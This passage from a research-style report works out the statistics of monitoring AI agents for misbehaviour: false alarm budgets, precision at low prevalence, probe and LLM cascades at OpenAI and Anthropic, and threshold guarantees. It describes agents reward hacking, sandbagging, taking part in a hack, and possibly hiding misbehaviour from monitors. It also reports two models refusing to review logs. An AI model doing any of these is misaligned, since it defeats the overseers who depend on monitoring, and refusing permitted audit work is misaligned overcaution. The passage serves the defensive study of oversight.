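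Giving Llama more evidence made its alarms less informative, although a developer who looked only at recall would have called it an improvement. With the first prompt and only the action log, Llama caught ten of the 14 exploits and flagged ten of the 35 honest failures, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. When Kezendirane added the list of changes, Llama caught 13 exploits but flagged 20 honest failures, and the ratio fell to 1.6.

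Gemini's better result was nine true alarms and one false alarm, or 90% precision, in a test where about a quarter of the runs contained an exploit. At a prevalence of 2%, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 37%. But one false alarm in 44 honest runs is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate between 0.4% and 12%, so precision at 2% prevalence could be as low as 10% or as high as 77%, even if the measured recall is exactly right. For the invented company, the measured rates give a precision of 0.3%.

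### Auditing agents at scale

Investigators already depend on AI to read agents' logs. After OpenAI's agents were involved in a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, the research organisation METR spent roughly $400,000 on language models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) starts from that investigation and tests how well such AI auditors work.

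Hall and Thompson mainly used MALT, a METR dataset of logs from leading models working on software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the logs for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave the logs to five language models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, with a prompt close to METR's original. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best of these models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The sandbagging cases were mostly artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage its task, then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

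OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises the results as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, and gives GPT-5's recall for reward hacking as 98%. The ratio of 1.5 false alarms per true one depends on the prevalence of misbehaviour, which the summary omits. If the ratio refers to 98% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, Bayes' rule implies that about 3.3% of the logs contained misbehaviour, not far from the 2% that Zhang found for each behaviour in real coding sessions. For the invented company, the same recall and false alarm rate would produce 98 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, or 510 false alarms per true one.

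Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. This makes sense at a prevalence of a few per cent. Estimating a prevalence of 0.01% would be much harder, because the auditor would raise about 50,090 alarms a week, compared with 50,000 if no agent misbehaved, and a tiny error in the assumed false alarm rate would hide the difference.

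### The same limit in predicting violence

US courts use statistical tools to help decide which defendants to detain before trial. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) applies the odds form of Bayes' rule to tools that predict violence. In most places, police re-arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At a rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates from published studies that current tools achieve ratios of 2 to 6, so 6% to 16% of the labels would be right.

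A tool can have much higher precision where the outcome is more common. Pollanen estimates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a widely used tool, in Broward County, Florida, where the outcome's rate was 17.3%. That gives a precision of 47%, but with the same likelihood ratio and a rate of 3%, precision would be 12%.

Pollanen also proves that recalibration doesn't help. Recalibration adjusts scores so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 go on to reoffend. But if it keeps everyone in the same order, a threshold that flags a given number of people will flag the same people as before. Recalibrating a misbehaviour detector in this way can therefore make its scores easier to interpret, but can't reduce the number of false alarms at a given recall.

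The paper also discusses how heavy policing creates hard negatives. People in heavily policed groups accumulate more arrests and other recorded risk factors, even if they will not reoffend. In Pollanen's model, this raises the false alarm rate for those groups and lowers the best precision a tool can achieve for them. The model assumes that future offenders have the same records in every group. Pollanen notes that if heavy policing also adds to their records, better recall could partly offset the extra false alarms. AI agents may present a similar problem, since an agent that administers servers will legitimately run many more dangerous-looking commands than one that writes e-mails.

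Bayes' rule determines the likelihood ratio that a label needs, but whether a tool can reach it is an empirical question, so the "wall" is less absolute than its name suggests. Pollanen's range of 2 to 6 describes current tools at their current thresholds. Detecting misbehaviour should also be easier in one respect than predicting what a person will do, as a court must, because a detector that reads a finished session looks for something that has already happened. The 50% standard doesn't directly apply to misbehaviour detectors. Pollanen takes it from the legal standard of "more likely than not" because a label can lead to someone losing their freedom. If a false alarm takes a reviewer only five minutes to check, a much lower precision may be acceptable. The next section covers how much lower.

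### How to report precision

Precision depends on the prevalence of misbehaviour as well as on the detector, which is a good reason not to compare detectors by the precision they achieved on different test sets. But an operator still needs to know how many alarms will be true.

Developers can report recall and the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold, then calculate precision for a stated range of prevalences. They should give separate false alarm rates for ordinary work and for hard negatives, so that operators can weight the two rates to match their own mix of cases. They should never report precision without recall, because they can often raise precision by setting the threshold so high that the detector flags only the most blatant cases.

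Estimating how many alarms are true doesn't require a test set with realistic prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues originally discarded attacked sessions until only the desired share remained. When they instead kept every session and adjusted the weights, the uncertainty interval for the area under the precision–recall curve became less than half as wide.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same when prevalence changes, which may be wrong. For instance, misbehaviour may become more common because a new model has found a new way to cheat, and the detector may be worse at recognising it. A new group of customers could bring different innocent work as well as more misbehaviour, and this could change the false alarm rate.

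Suppose the invented company's detector has 80% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, but the company knows only that prevalence is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Precision could be anywhere from 44% to 0.8%, because the detector might find 800 misbehaving sessions a week or only eight. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms a week in either case, since nearly all sessions are innocent. The company can therefore plan its reviewers' workload reasonably well before it knows how often its agents misbehave.

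## How many false alarms can a deployment afford?

The invented company's reviewers can check 1,000 alarms a week, and some of those will be true, so the company can handle just under 1,000 false alarms a week. This is its false alarm budget. Other deployments will have different budgets, depending on what an alarm triggers, how long it takes to deal with and how much damage a missed case would do.

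### From staff time to a false alarm rate

Let N be the number of sessions a week and K the number of alarms that staff can check. With prevalence π, recall R and false alarm rate F, the expected number of alarms stays within capacity if

N × (πR + (1 − π)F) ≤ K

When misbehaviour is rare, πR is tiny, so the highest false alarm rate that reviewers can handle is roughly K/N. For the company, that is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%. The exact limit is slightly lower because reviewers also spend time on true alarms.

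If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with d = 3 (AUROC 0.98) finds about 46 of the 100 misbehaving sessions at that limit, and one with d = 2 (AUROC 0.92) finds about 14. The table shows how these numbers change with the number of checks:

| Checks per week | Highest false alarm rate | Found with d = 3 | Found with d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | just under 0.01% | 22 | 4 |
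| 1,000 | just under 0.1% | 46 | 14 |
| 10,000 | just under 1% | 75 | 37 |
| 100,000 | just under 10% | 96 | 76 |

The better detector finds more with 1,000 checks than the weaker one does with 10,000. Extra checks also bring diminishing returns. With d = 3, going from 100 checks to 1,000 finds one more misbehaving session for every 38 extra checks, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 finds one more for every 310.

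The number of alarms the staff can check depends on how long each check takes. At five minutes each, 1,000 checks take 83 hours, or about two full-time jobs. But in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, auditors spent 90 minutes on each record and still did only slightly better than chance. At that pace, 83 hours covers only 55 checks, and the highest false alarm rate the staff can handle drops to about 0.005%.

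Deadlines further reduce how many alarms staff can handle. OpenAI, for example, allows 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false. Its high-priority alarms immediately page security and research staff, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. A thousand alarms a week is about six an hour, day and night. If each took the full 30 minutes, an average of three people would be busy at any moment, and a burst of alarms would require more. A company with such a deadline needs either spare staff or a stricter threshold than the weekly total alone would require.

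When alarms block actions automatically, the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much disruption users will accept. The overall rate can be low even if a few users are blocked often. If the company's 1,000 false alarms all fell on the 1% of sessions in which customers test their own security, the detector would block one in ten of those sessions. Gao suggests that an operator could apply the false alarm limit to each group separately, but the operator would then need enough innocent cases from every group to set and check the thresholds.

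### What counts as one alarm

Suppose a detector scores every step of a session, raises an alarm on an innocent step with probability p, and flags the session if any step raises an alarm. An innocent session with n steps escapes only if all n steps stay below the threshold. If the steps are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

false alarm rate per session = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a rate of 5% per step, the detector flags 23% of innocent five-step sessions, 40% of ten-step sessions and 64% of 20-step sessions.

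Steps in the same session usually aren't independent. An agent that administers a server may produce one suspicious-looking command after another. Gao gives bounds that hold whatever the dependence:

p ≤ false alarm rate per session ≤ min(1, np)

The share of sessions with a false alarm equals the per-step rate, p, if all the steps in a session always raise false alarms together. It equals np if sessions have n steps and never more than one false alarm. For ten steps at 5%, it can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. In Raghav's test of a probe for leaked secrets, 5.5% of calls and 59% of runs had false alarms. If each run had consisted of 20 independent calls, the expected share of runs with false alarms would have been 68%.

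The bounds also help interpret published results. Runs in *AgentDecept* have about 16 turns, so a false alarm rate of 1% per turn for its deception probe could mean alarms in up to 16% of honest runs.

Long sessions make detection harder if the misbehaviour happens in a single step. Suppose the company will accept false alarms on 0.1% of innocent sessions, and its detector separates misbehaving steps from innocent ones by d = 3. For one-step sessions, recall is 46%. With ten independent steps, the false alarm rate per step has to fall to 0.01%, and recall drops to 24%. With 100 steps, recall drops to 10%. Misbehaviour that continues over many steps is easier to catch because the detector has several chances to flag it.

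A developer can avoid these assumptions by choosing the threshold from whole innocent sessions. The developer needs only the highest score in each session to work out what share of sessions any threshold would flag. However, the test has to use the same unit as the deployment. Gao's unit of ten attempts at a task suits a system that retries its tasks but overstates false alarms for a system that tries each task once.

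Counting in very small units can also make the number of alarms hard to interpret. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested detectors that score each frame of surveillance video for unusual events. At thresholds that caught 90% of unusual frames, the median result was 31,931 false alarms an hour, or about nine a second. Grouping the alarms by minute would be more realistic, since a guard wouldn't look at each frame separately, and would cap them at 60 an hour. But grouping helps only when alarms come in clusters. Here nearly every minute would still contain one, because the video had 36,000 frames an hour and the detectors flagged almost nine in ten of the normal ones.

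### Setting the threshold by cost

Instead of starting from the number of staff, an operator can compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a miss. Let p now be the probability that a particular session is misbehaving, given its score. If the operator raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If the operator doesn't, the expected cost is p × C(miss). An alarm is cheaper when

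p/(1 − p) > C(false alarm)/C(miss)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the prior odds, π/(1 − π), times the likelihood ratio of the score. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the threshold:

likelihood ratio > (1 − π) × C(false alarm) / (π × C(miss))

C(miss) should include only the damage that an alarm would have prevented, which may be little if the detector reads sessions after they finish.

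Suppose a check costs the company $10. For the detector with d = 3, the best threshold depends on the price of a miss as follows:

| Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed | False alarm rate | Recall | Alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 0.12% | 49% | 1,250 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 1.2% | 77% | 11,700 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 6.7% | 93% | 66,900 |

The company can also work backwards from the number of checks to the cost of a miss. With 1,000 checks a week, it has to set its threshold at a likelihood ratio of about 123, which would be the best threshold if a miss cost about $800. If managers believe a missed session does more damage than that, they should pay for more checks.

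The decision to add or remove checks depends on how much it costs to find one more misbehaving session. Among sessions that only just reach the threshold, about one in 82 is misbehaving, so finding another costs about $820. Precision understates this cost because it averages over all the alarms, including those with the highest scores. About 4.6% of the 1,000 alarms are true, or one in 22, which gives an average cost of $220 per true alarm.

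### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced a related method, decision curve analysis, to judge whether a medical prediction model would improve doctors' decisions. It converts false alarms into the same unit as true ones:

net benefit = (true alarms − w × false alarms) / N

where w is C(false alarm)/C(miss). A decision curve plots net benefit against the probability of disease at which a doctor would just be willing to treat, which is another way of expressing w. The plot also shows the results of treating everyone and treating nobody, since a model is useful only if it beats both.

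The company's alternatives to using a detector are to review every session or none. The table compares both with the detector that has 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The values are not divided by N, so a value of 70 is equivalent to finding 70 misbehaving sessions a week with no false alarms.

| Cost of a miss | Review nothing | Use the detector | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 0 | −20 | −9,899 |
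| 1,000 false alarms | 0 | 70 | −900 |
| 100,000 false alarms | 0 | 80 | 90 |

At this threshold, the detector is the best option if a miss is between about 125 and 49,500 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the company would do better to ignore the alarms. Above it, even a million checks would be worthwhile, assuming reviewers recognised all the misbehaviour they saw.

Unlike AUROC, net benefit depends on prevalence, the threshold and how harmful each kind of error is. But it doesn't account for limited review capacity, and this detector raises about ten times as many alarms as the company can check. The company should therefore compare only thresholds that produce few enough alarms for its reviewers to check.

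### Pricing a catastrophe

Both methods require putting a price on a miss, which is hardest for the misbehaviour that matters most. Suppose the worst outcome of a misbehaving session would cost $10 billion. If one missed session in a million led to that outcome, a miss would cost $10,000 on average, and the best threshold would produce 11,700 alarms a week. If one in 10,000 did, a miss would cost $1 million on average, and the best threshold would produce 232,000 alarms a week. Nobody has the data to choose between these probabilities, and some outcomes, such as deaths, have no agreed price.

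The formula also assumes that the harms from separate misses simply add up. If the same fault in a model causes 100 misbehaving sessions a week, the first one that reviewers find may enable developers to fix the fault, and finding the others is then much less useful. A detector with 46% recall would be very useful in that case, but it would be poor protection against a single attempt to do irreversible damage, because it would have a 54% chance of missing the attempt.

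Gao therefore prefers to fix a false alarm budget and choose the threshold that catches the most misbehaviour within it. The operator then doesn't have to put a dollar value on a miss, but any budget still implies one, such as the $800 above. It makes sense to calculate that value and consider whether it is defensible. An operator can also set separate budgets for different behaviours, so that alarms about cheating on tests don't use up the budget for alarms about attempts to copy the model's weights.

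### How a cascade reduces false alarms

In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute scores every session and passes suspicious ones to a detector that uses more. Suppose the company's first stage has 95% recall and a 2% false alarm rate, and the second stage catches 90% of the misbehaving sessions it receives and flags 3% of the innocent ones.

| | Misbehaving sessions | Innocent sessions | Precision |
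|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After stage one | 95 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| After stage two | about 86 | about 600 | 12.5% |

Reviewers get about 685 alarms a week, well within their capacity. The cascade as a whole has 86% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.06%. To match that, two bell curves of equal width would have to be about 4.3 standard deviations apart (d ≈ 4.3).

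The first stage would be useless on its own, since only one in 200 of its alarms is true. But it costs little to run, and it reduces the second stage's work by 98%. The cost per session is

c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on one session and e is the share of sessions that the first stage passes on. As long as the second stage can afford the extra work, the first stage should have a low threshold, because any session it misses is lost for good.

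Even 20,000 sessions a week can be too many if the second stage is very expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack cost roughly $300 per transcript, and at that price the second stage would cost about $6 million a week. A company that wanted such thorough analysis would need another stage in between to reduce the number of sessions.

The arithmetic depends on measuring the second stage's error rates on the cases it receives. The first stage has already flagged the innocent sessions among them, so the second may well flag them too. Suppose a developer measures the second stage's 3% false alarm rate on all innocent traffic. If 1% of innocent sessions are hard negatives, and each stage flags half of the ones it sees, about 2,500 hard negatives will get through both stages, along with about 380 ordinary sessions. Reviewers will face almost 2,900 false alarms a week instead of 600,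 even though each detector's overall error rates are as measured. In the worst case, the second stage would clear none of the first stage's 20,000 false alarms.

Correlation matters much less for recall here. If the stages have 95% and 90% recall on all misbehaving sessions, the cascade catches between 85% and 90% of them, however much the stages' misses overlap. It catches 90% when the second stage would also miss every session that the first stage misses.

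### Cascades at AI companies

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's defence against users who seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It targets misuse by users rather than misbehaviour by the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four versions:

| Version | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
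|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The formula accounts for most of the compute saved between the last two versions. In the first cascade, the small model used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger model on everything. In the second, the probe used almost no compute and passed on 5.5%, so the total was about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic puts the final system's extra compute at about 1%.

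Anthropic tested the final version in a shadow run on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. Per million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 on for further checking, and the whole system flagged about 500. Fewer than one in 100 of the probe's alarms therefore led to a flag, which is tolerable because the others only used some computing time. Some of the 500 were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the false alarm rate was probably below 0.05%. Because that rate is per exchange, a conversation with 20 exchanges could have up to a 1% chance of a refusal.

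The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for Anthropic's original system. But the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the single classifier refused less than the final cascade, so most of the improvement came from something other than the cascade. The evidence on missed attacks is weak. If the oldest and newest versions were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newest would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

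The paper also found that, on attempted attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a language model's scores than two language models' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a language model's blocked more attacks than using either alone, so the final system combines both scores instead of discarding the probe's after the first stage. These correlations were measured only on attacks, so they don't show how often the detectors raise the same false alarms. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did, even with thresholds set to refuse the same share of ordinary chat.

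Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that pairing a probe with a language model detected requests for help with cyberattacks with high accuracy while using little compute. The company has used their findings in deploying probes in its Gemini products.

OpenAI's cascade is closer to the invented company's problem because it looks for misbehaviour by the company's own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that run before people respond: activation probes, a language model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them and a further automated investigation. According to SecurityWeek, the probes inspect every token the model writes, and the investigators search its reasoning and tool calls for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destruction or attempts to bypass safeguards.

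OpenAI announced the stricter monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026 after the Hugging Face hack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI won't pass this on to customers. Anthropic's 1% is for a narrower task. A classifier that checks one exchange for weapons information has much less to read than an agent that investigates a long session.

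Figures on the alarms that reach OpenAI's staff are harder to interpret. LLMBase, a website about language models, described an earlier OpenAI system that reviewed internal coding agents within 30 minutes of each session's end. About 1,000 conversations raised alarms of moderate severity that people had to review. The system also flagged every case that employees had reported. That is weak evidence of high recall, because employees can only report misbehaviour that they notice, and a capable agent might hide the rest. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure how much the system misses in real traffic.

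### Human reviewers miss things too

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who opens a misbehaving session will recognise the misbehaviour. Experiments on visual search suggest that people often miss targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images for particular objects, as airport staff search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% or fewer did.

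Later eye-tracking studies found that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Professionals do this too. When researchers added images of known cancers to the normal workload of a breast screening clinic, staff missed more than twice as many as when the same images were in a set with many cancers. Telling people how likely the next target is doesn't remove the effect.

For someone reviewing alarms, the prevalence of misbehaviour is the detector's precision, which is 12.5% for the company's cascade. If its reviewers missed 16% of the misbehaviour they were shown, they would recognise about 72 of the 86 misbehaving sessions. Suppose the company then hired more staff and lowered its thresholds to flag 95 misbehaving sessions, which reduced precision to 1%. If reviewers now missed 30%, they would recognise only about 67, so the extra alarms would have made the outcome worse.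 The cost formula doesn't account for this effect. Reading a transcript is very different from glancing at an image, so the real miss rates could be higher or lower.

False alarms also make people slower to respond, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in a month from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive care patients. They checked roughly 12,700 heart rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when there had been more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. Busy periods could explain part of that difference.

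Computer security teams have similar complaints. Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) interviewed and surveyed analysts for *99% False Positives*. Many of the alarms that analysts dismissed had correctly detected what they were designed to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Analysts could recognise this only if they knew how the organisation normally worked. A reviewer of AI agents will often need similar knowledge, such as whether a customer had asked the agent to delete its logs. An alarm that includes the customer's instructions may therefore be much quicker to check.

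The company could borrow a remedy from airports, which insert artificial targets into the work, by adding known examples of misbehaviour to its reviewers' queue. This would also measure how many they miss. Raising the share of misbehaving sessions in the queue from 12.5% to 50% would take about 514 examples a week, for a total of 1,200 checks, which is more than the staff can handle. Using only the 315 spare checks would raise the share to 40% but leave no time for random checks of unflagged sessions. The examples would also need to be realistic, or reviewers could learn to recognise them without paying more attention to the other sessions.

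## How much data is needed to establish a rare error rate?

To show that an error rate is below some limit, a developer needs the number of independent cases to be at least three divided by that limit. For the invented company's limit of 0.1%, that means about 3,000 innocent sessions with no false alarms. Measuring recall usually takes far fewer cases, but they must involve misbehaviour, which makes them much harder to collect.

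### The rule of three

If a detector's true false alarm rate is α, the chance that it raises no alarm on n independent innocent cases is (1 − α)ⁿ. Once n is large enough to bring that chance down to 5%, a test without any alarms gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below α. With δ for the accepted risk of being wrong, the requirement is

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| Limit on the false alarm rate | Innocent cases needed, with no alarms |
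|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/α. If a detector raises no alarms on n cases, its true alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n. This bound, known as the rule of three, puts all of the 5% risk on one side. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, and its upper end is about 3.7/n.

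These are minimum sample sizes, and a good detector can easily fail such a small test. Suppose the company tests 2,995 sessions and the true false alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit. The detector has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms, which it must do to pass. Even at a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

A larger test can allow some alarms. With one alarm, the company would need about 4,700 sessions to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and with two it would need about 6,300. If it tested 19,400 sessions and accepted up to 12 alarms, a detector with a true rate of 0.05% would pass 82% of the time. As with any significance test, the company should choose the number of sessions in advance.

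### Recall from a few misbehaving cases

In Gao's test on hijacked agents, one probe caught 20 of the 38 successful hijackings, with its threshold set to limit false alarms to 10%. Its measured recall was 53%, but Gao gives a 95% interval of 36% to 69%.

This is a Clopper–Pearson interval, calculated from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is 36% because a detector with that true recall would catch 20 or more of 38 cases only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is 69% because a detector with that true recall would catch 20 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the company's sessions resembled these cases, the probe might find between 36 and 69 of the 100 misbehaving sessions each week.

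At the stricter threshold, set for a 5% limit on false alarms, the probe caught two of the 38 misbehaviour cases and raised no false alarms on 75 innocent ones. The interval for recall is 0.6% to 18%. The interval for the false alarm rate goes up to 4.8%, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the probe meets even a 5% limit.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. If recall is near 50%, about 100 misbehaving cases give a margin of error of ten percentage points, and 400 give a margin of five. A detector that catches 80 of 100 has an interval of 71% to 87%. That is precise enough for most decisions about a detector, but 100 innocent cases are far too few to establish a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

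### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A detector can exceed a 5% limit on false alarms even if its threshold flags no more than 5% of the calibration cases. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, chose the lowest such threshold in each of 1,000 simulated datasets with roughly 500 innocent cases apiece. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false alarm rate below 5%, because the top 5% of a sample is about as likely to start too low as too high. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

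Their method, Neyman–Pearson classification, looks for the highest recall that a limit on false alarms allows. It sets a stricter threshold than the obvious one, by an amount that depends on the size of the calibration set:

1. Train the detector, keeping n innocent cases apart as the calibration set.
2. Score the calibration cases and rank them from highest to lowest.
3. For each rank r, calculate the risk that a threshold at the r-th highest score would have a true false alarm rate above the limit α.
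4. Choose the lowest score whose risk is at most δ, and raise an alarm only for scores above it.
5. If the risk is too high even at the top score, set no threshold.

The third step works for scores with any distribution. Suppose the ideal threshold is the score that exactly a share α of innocent cases exceed. The r-th highest calibration score can fall below it only if fewer than r calibration cases scored above the ideal threshold. Each case does so with probability α, so the risk is the chance of fewer than r heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α:

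risk = Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding up the terms from i = 0 to r − 1

For the highest score, r is 1 and the formula reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, the same expression as in the rule of three.

Gao had 100 innocent calibration cases in the hijacking test. With that many cases and a 5% limit, the risks are:

| Threshold | Calibration cases above it | Risk that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 0.6% |
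| Second highest | 1 | 3.7% |
| Third highest | 2 | 12% |
| Fourth highest | 3 | 26% |
| Sixth highest | 5 | 62% |

The method uses the second-highest score. The obvious approach would have used the sixth highest, which is more likely than not to exceed the limit.

In the test on failed web tasks, Gao had 23 independent innocent cases. If the threshold is set at the highest of 23 scores, there is a 31% risk that the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% and a 9% risk that it exceeds 10%. The method requires at least 59 cases for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold. A detector without a threshold never raises a false alarm, but Gao does not count that as a success. With 23 cases, the lowest limit the method could have supported is about 12%.

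Caution lowers recall, but by less as the calibration set grows. The table shows this for the company's limit of 0.1% and a detector with d = 3, assuming two bell curves of equal width. Recall is calculated at the average false alarm rate.

| Calibration sessions | Threshold | Average false alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2,995 | None | – | – |
| 2,995 | Highest score | 0.033% | 34% |
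| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.050% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.084% | 44% |
| Unlimited | Ideal | 0.1% | 46% |

Increasing the number of calibration sessions from 2,995 to 100,000 would let the same detector find about ten more misbehaving sessions every week. A company with a million sessions a week could easily collect the extra calibration sessions.

The guarantee still holds when scores are tied, as long as a score equal to the threshold raises no alarm. But ties can make the detector useless. If a language model gives its maximum score of 100 to several innocent calibration sessions, the threshold may end up at 100, and then no session can score high enough to raise an alarm.

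Hidden misbehaviour in the calibration set has a similar effect. A random sample of 2,995 of the company's sessions has a 26% chance of containing at least one misbehaving session. If that session has the highest score, its score becomes the threshold, and the detector will miss any misbehaviour that scores no higher. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that wrong labels can make the ranked-score method too cautious and proposes a correction that picks a lower threshold. An easier option for the company is to have reviewers read the few highest-scoring calibration sessions and remove any that contain misbehaviour.

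### On average, or with high confidence?

Conformal risk control is a related method that needs fewer cases but gives a weaker guarantee. For false alarms, it chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(false alarms in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

A new innocent case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the n calibration cases, so its chance of scoring above the r-th highest calibration score is r/(n + 1), or less if there are ties.

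This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The ranked-score method instead caps how often a calibration set leads to a threshold that breaks the limit.

| Limit on the false alarm rate | Cases needed for a guarantee on average | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With 100 calibration cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, conformal risk control would set the threshold at the fifth-highest score. The false alarm rate would then average just under 5%, but the rate for any particular threshold would have a 44% chance of exceeding 5%. Gao's 23 cases would have been enough to keep the average rate within 5%.

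Controlling the average false alarm rate is adequate for a company that recalibrates every week, since weeks with too many false alarms and weeks with too few will tend to balance out. A company that sets one threshold and keeps it for a year can't rely on this balancing, so it has good reason to collect a larger calibration set.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of guarantee to detectors that read a language model's output as it appears. A second model gives each step a safety score, and the detector raises an alarm at the first step that scores below a threshold. Because the researchers calibrated on whole outputs, the limit applies to the chance of any false alarm in an output, however many steps it has.

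The tests compared the single threshold with e-valuators, which train a separate statistical model for each step and add up the evidence as the output grows. They covered wrong solutions to mathematics problems and harmful conversations. The single threshold kept false alarms within the limits, but one version of the e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on answers from Mistral-7B, a small model. The e-valuators caught more of the wrong mathematics solutions, but later. The single threshold typically raised its alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, which matters if the alarm is meant to stop the output.

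A detector can stay within its guaranteed false alarm limit and still have low recall. Recall stayed below 80% with every method on one set of harmful conversations, but was close to 100% on another, for which the scoring model had special training. On Mistral's mathematics, the researchers replaced the scoring model with a signal Mistral already produces, the probability it gave to its least likely word or word fragment in each step. At a false alarm rate near 30%, recall fell from over 90% to about 50%. The evidence for the false alarm limit would look equally strong in a report on either detector, despite this difference in recall.

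Developers can instead calibrate for recall by ranking the scores of misbehaving cases and setting the threshold low enough to catch most of them. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 90%, they need at least 29 independent misbehaving cases, and with exactly 29 the threshold has to be low enough to flag all of them. Schirmer and colleagues also tested this approach and found that a low miss rate came with a high false alarm rate. With a single threshold, developers can guarantee one of the two rates but then have to measure the other.

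Both methods assume that live cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, which may stop being true after a model update or a change in customers. Conformal risk control requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The high-confidence version also requires its calibration cases to be independent of one another, as Gao points out.

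### Repeated runs of one task

Researchers often run an agent several times on each task, because its behaviour varies from run to run. These runs aren't independent, because they share the same instructions, files and tools. If a detector mistakes a legitimate server command for sabotage in one run, it will probably do so in the others.

Suppose a developer runs 100 innocent tasks ten times each and gets no alarms. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the false alarm rate would be below about 0.3%. If all ten runs of a task always gave the same result, the developer would have only 100 independent cases, and the rate could be as high as 3%.

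Most tests fall between these extremes. With N runs in total, m runs of each task and a correlation of ρ between the results of two runs of the same task, the effective sample size is

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For the 1,000 runs, a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of 526, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 182. If running a new task costs about as much as repeating an old one, the developer learns more about the false alarm rate from 1,000 different tasks.

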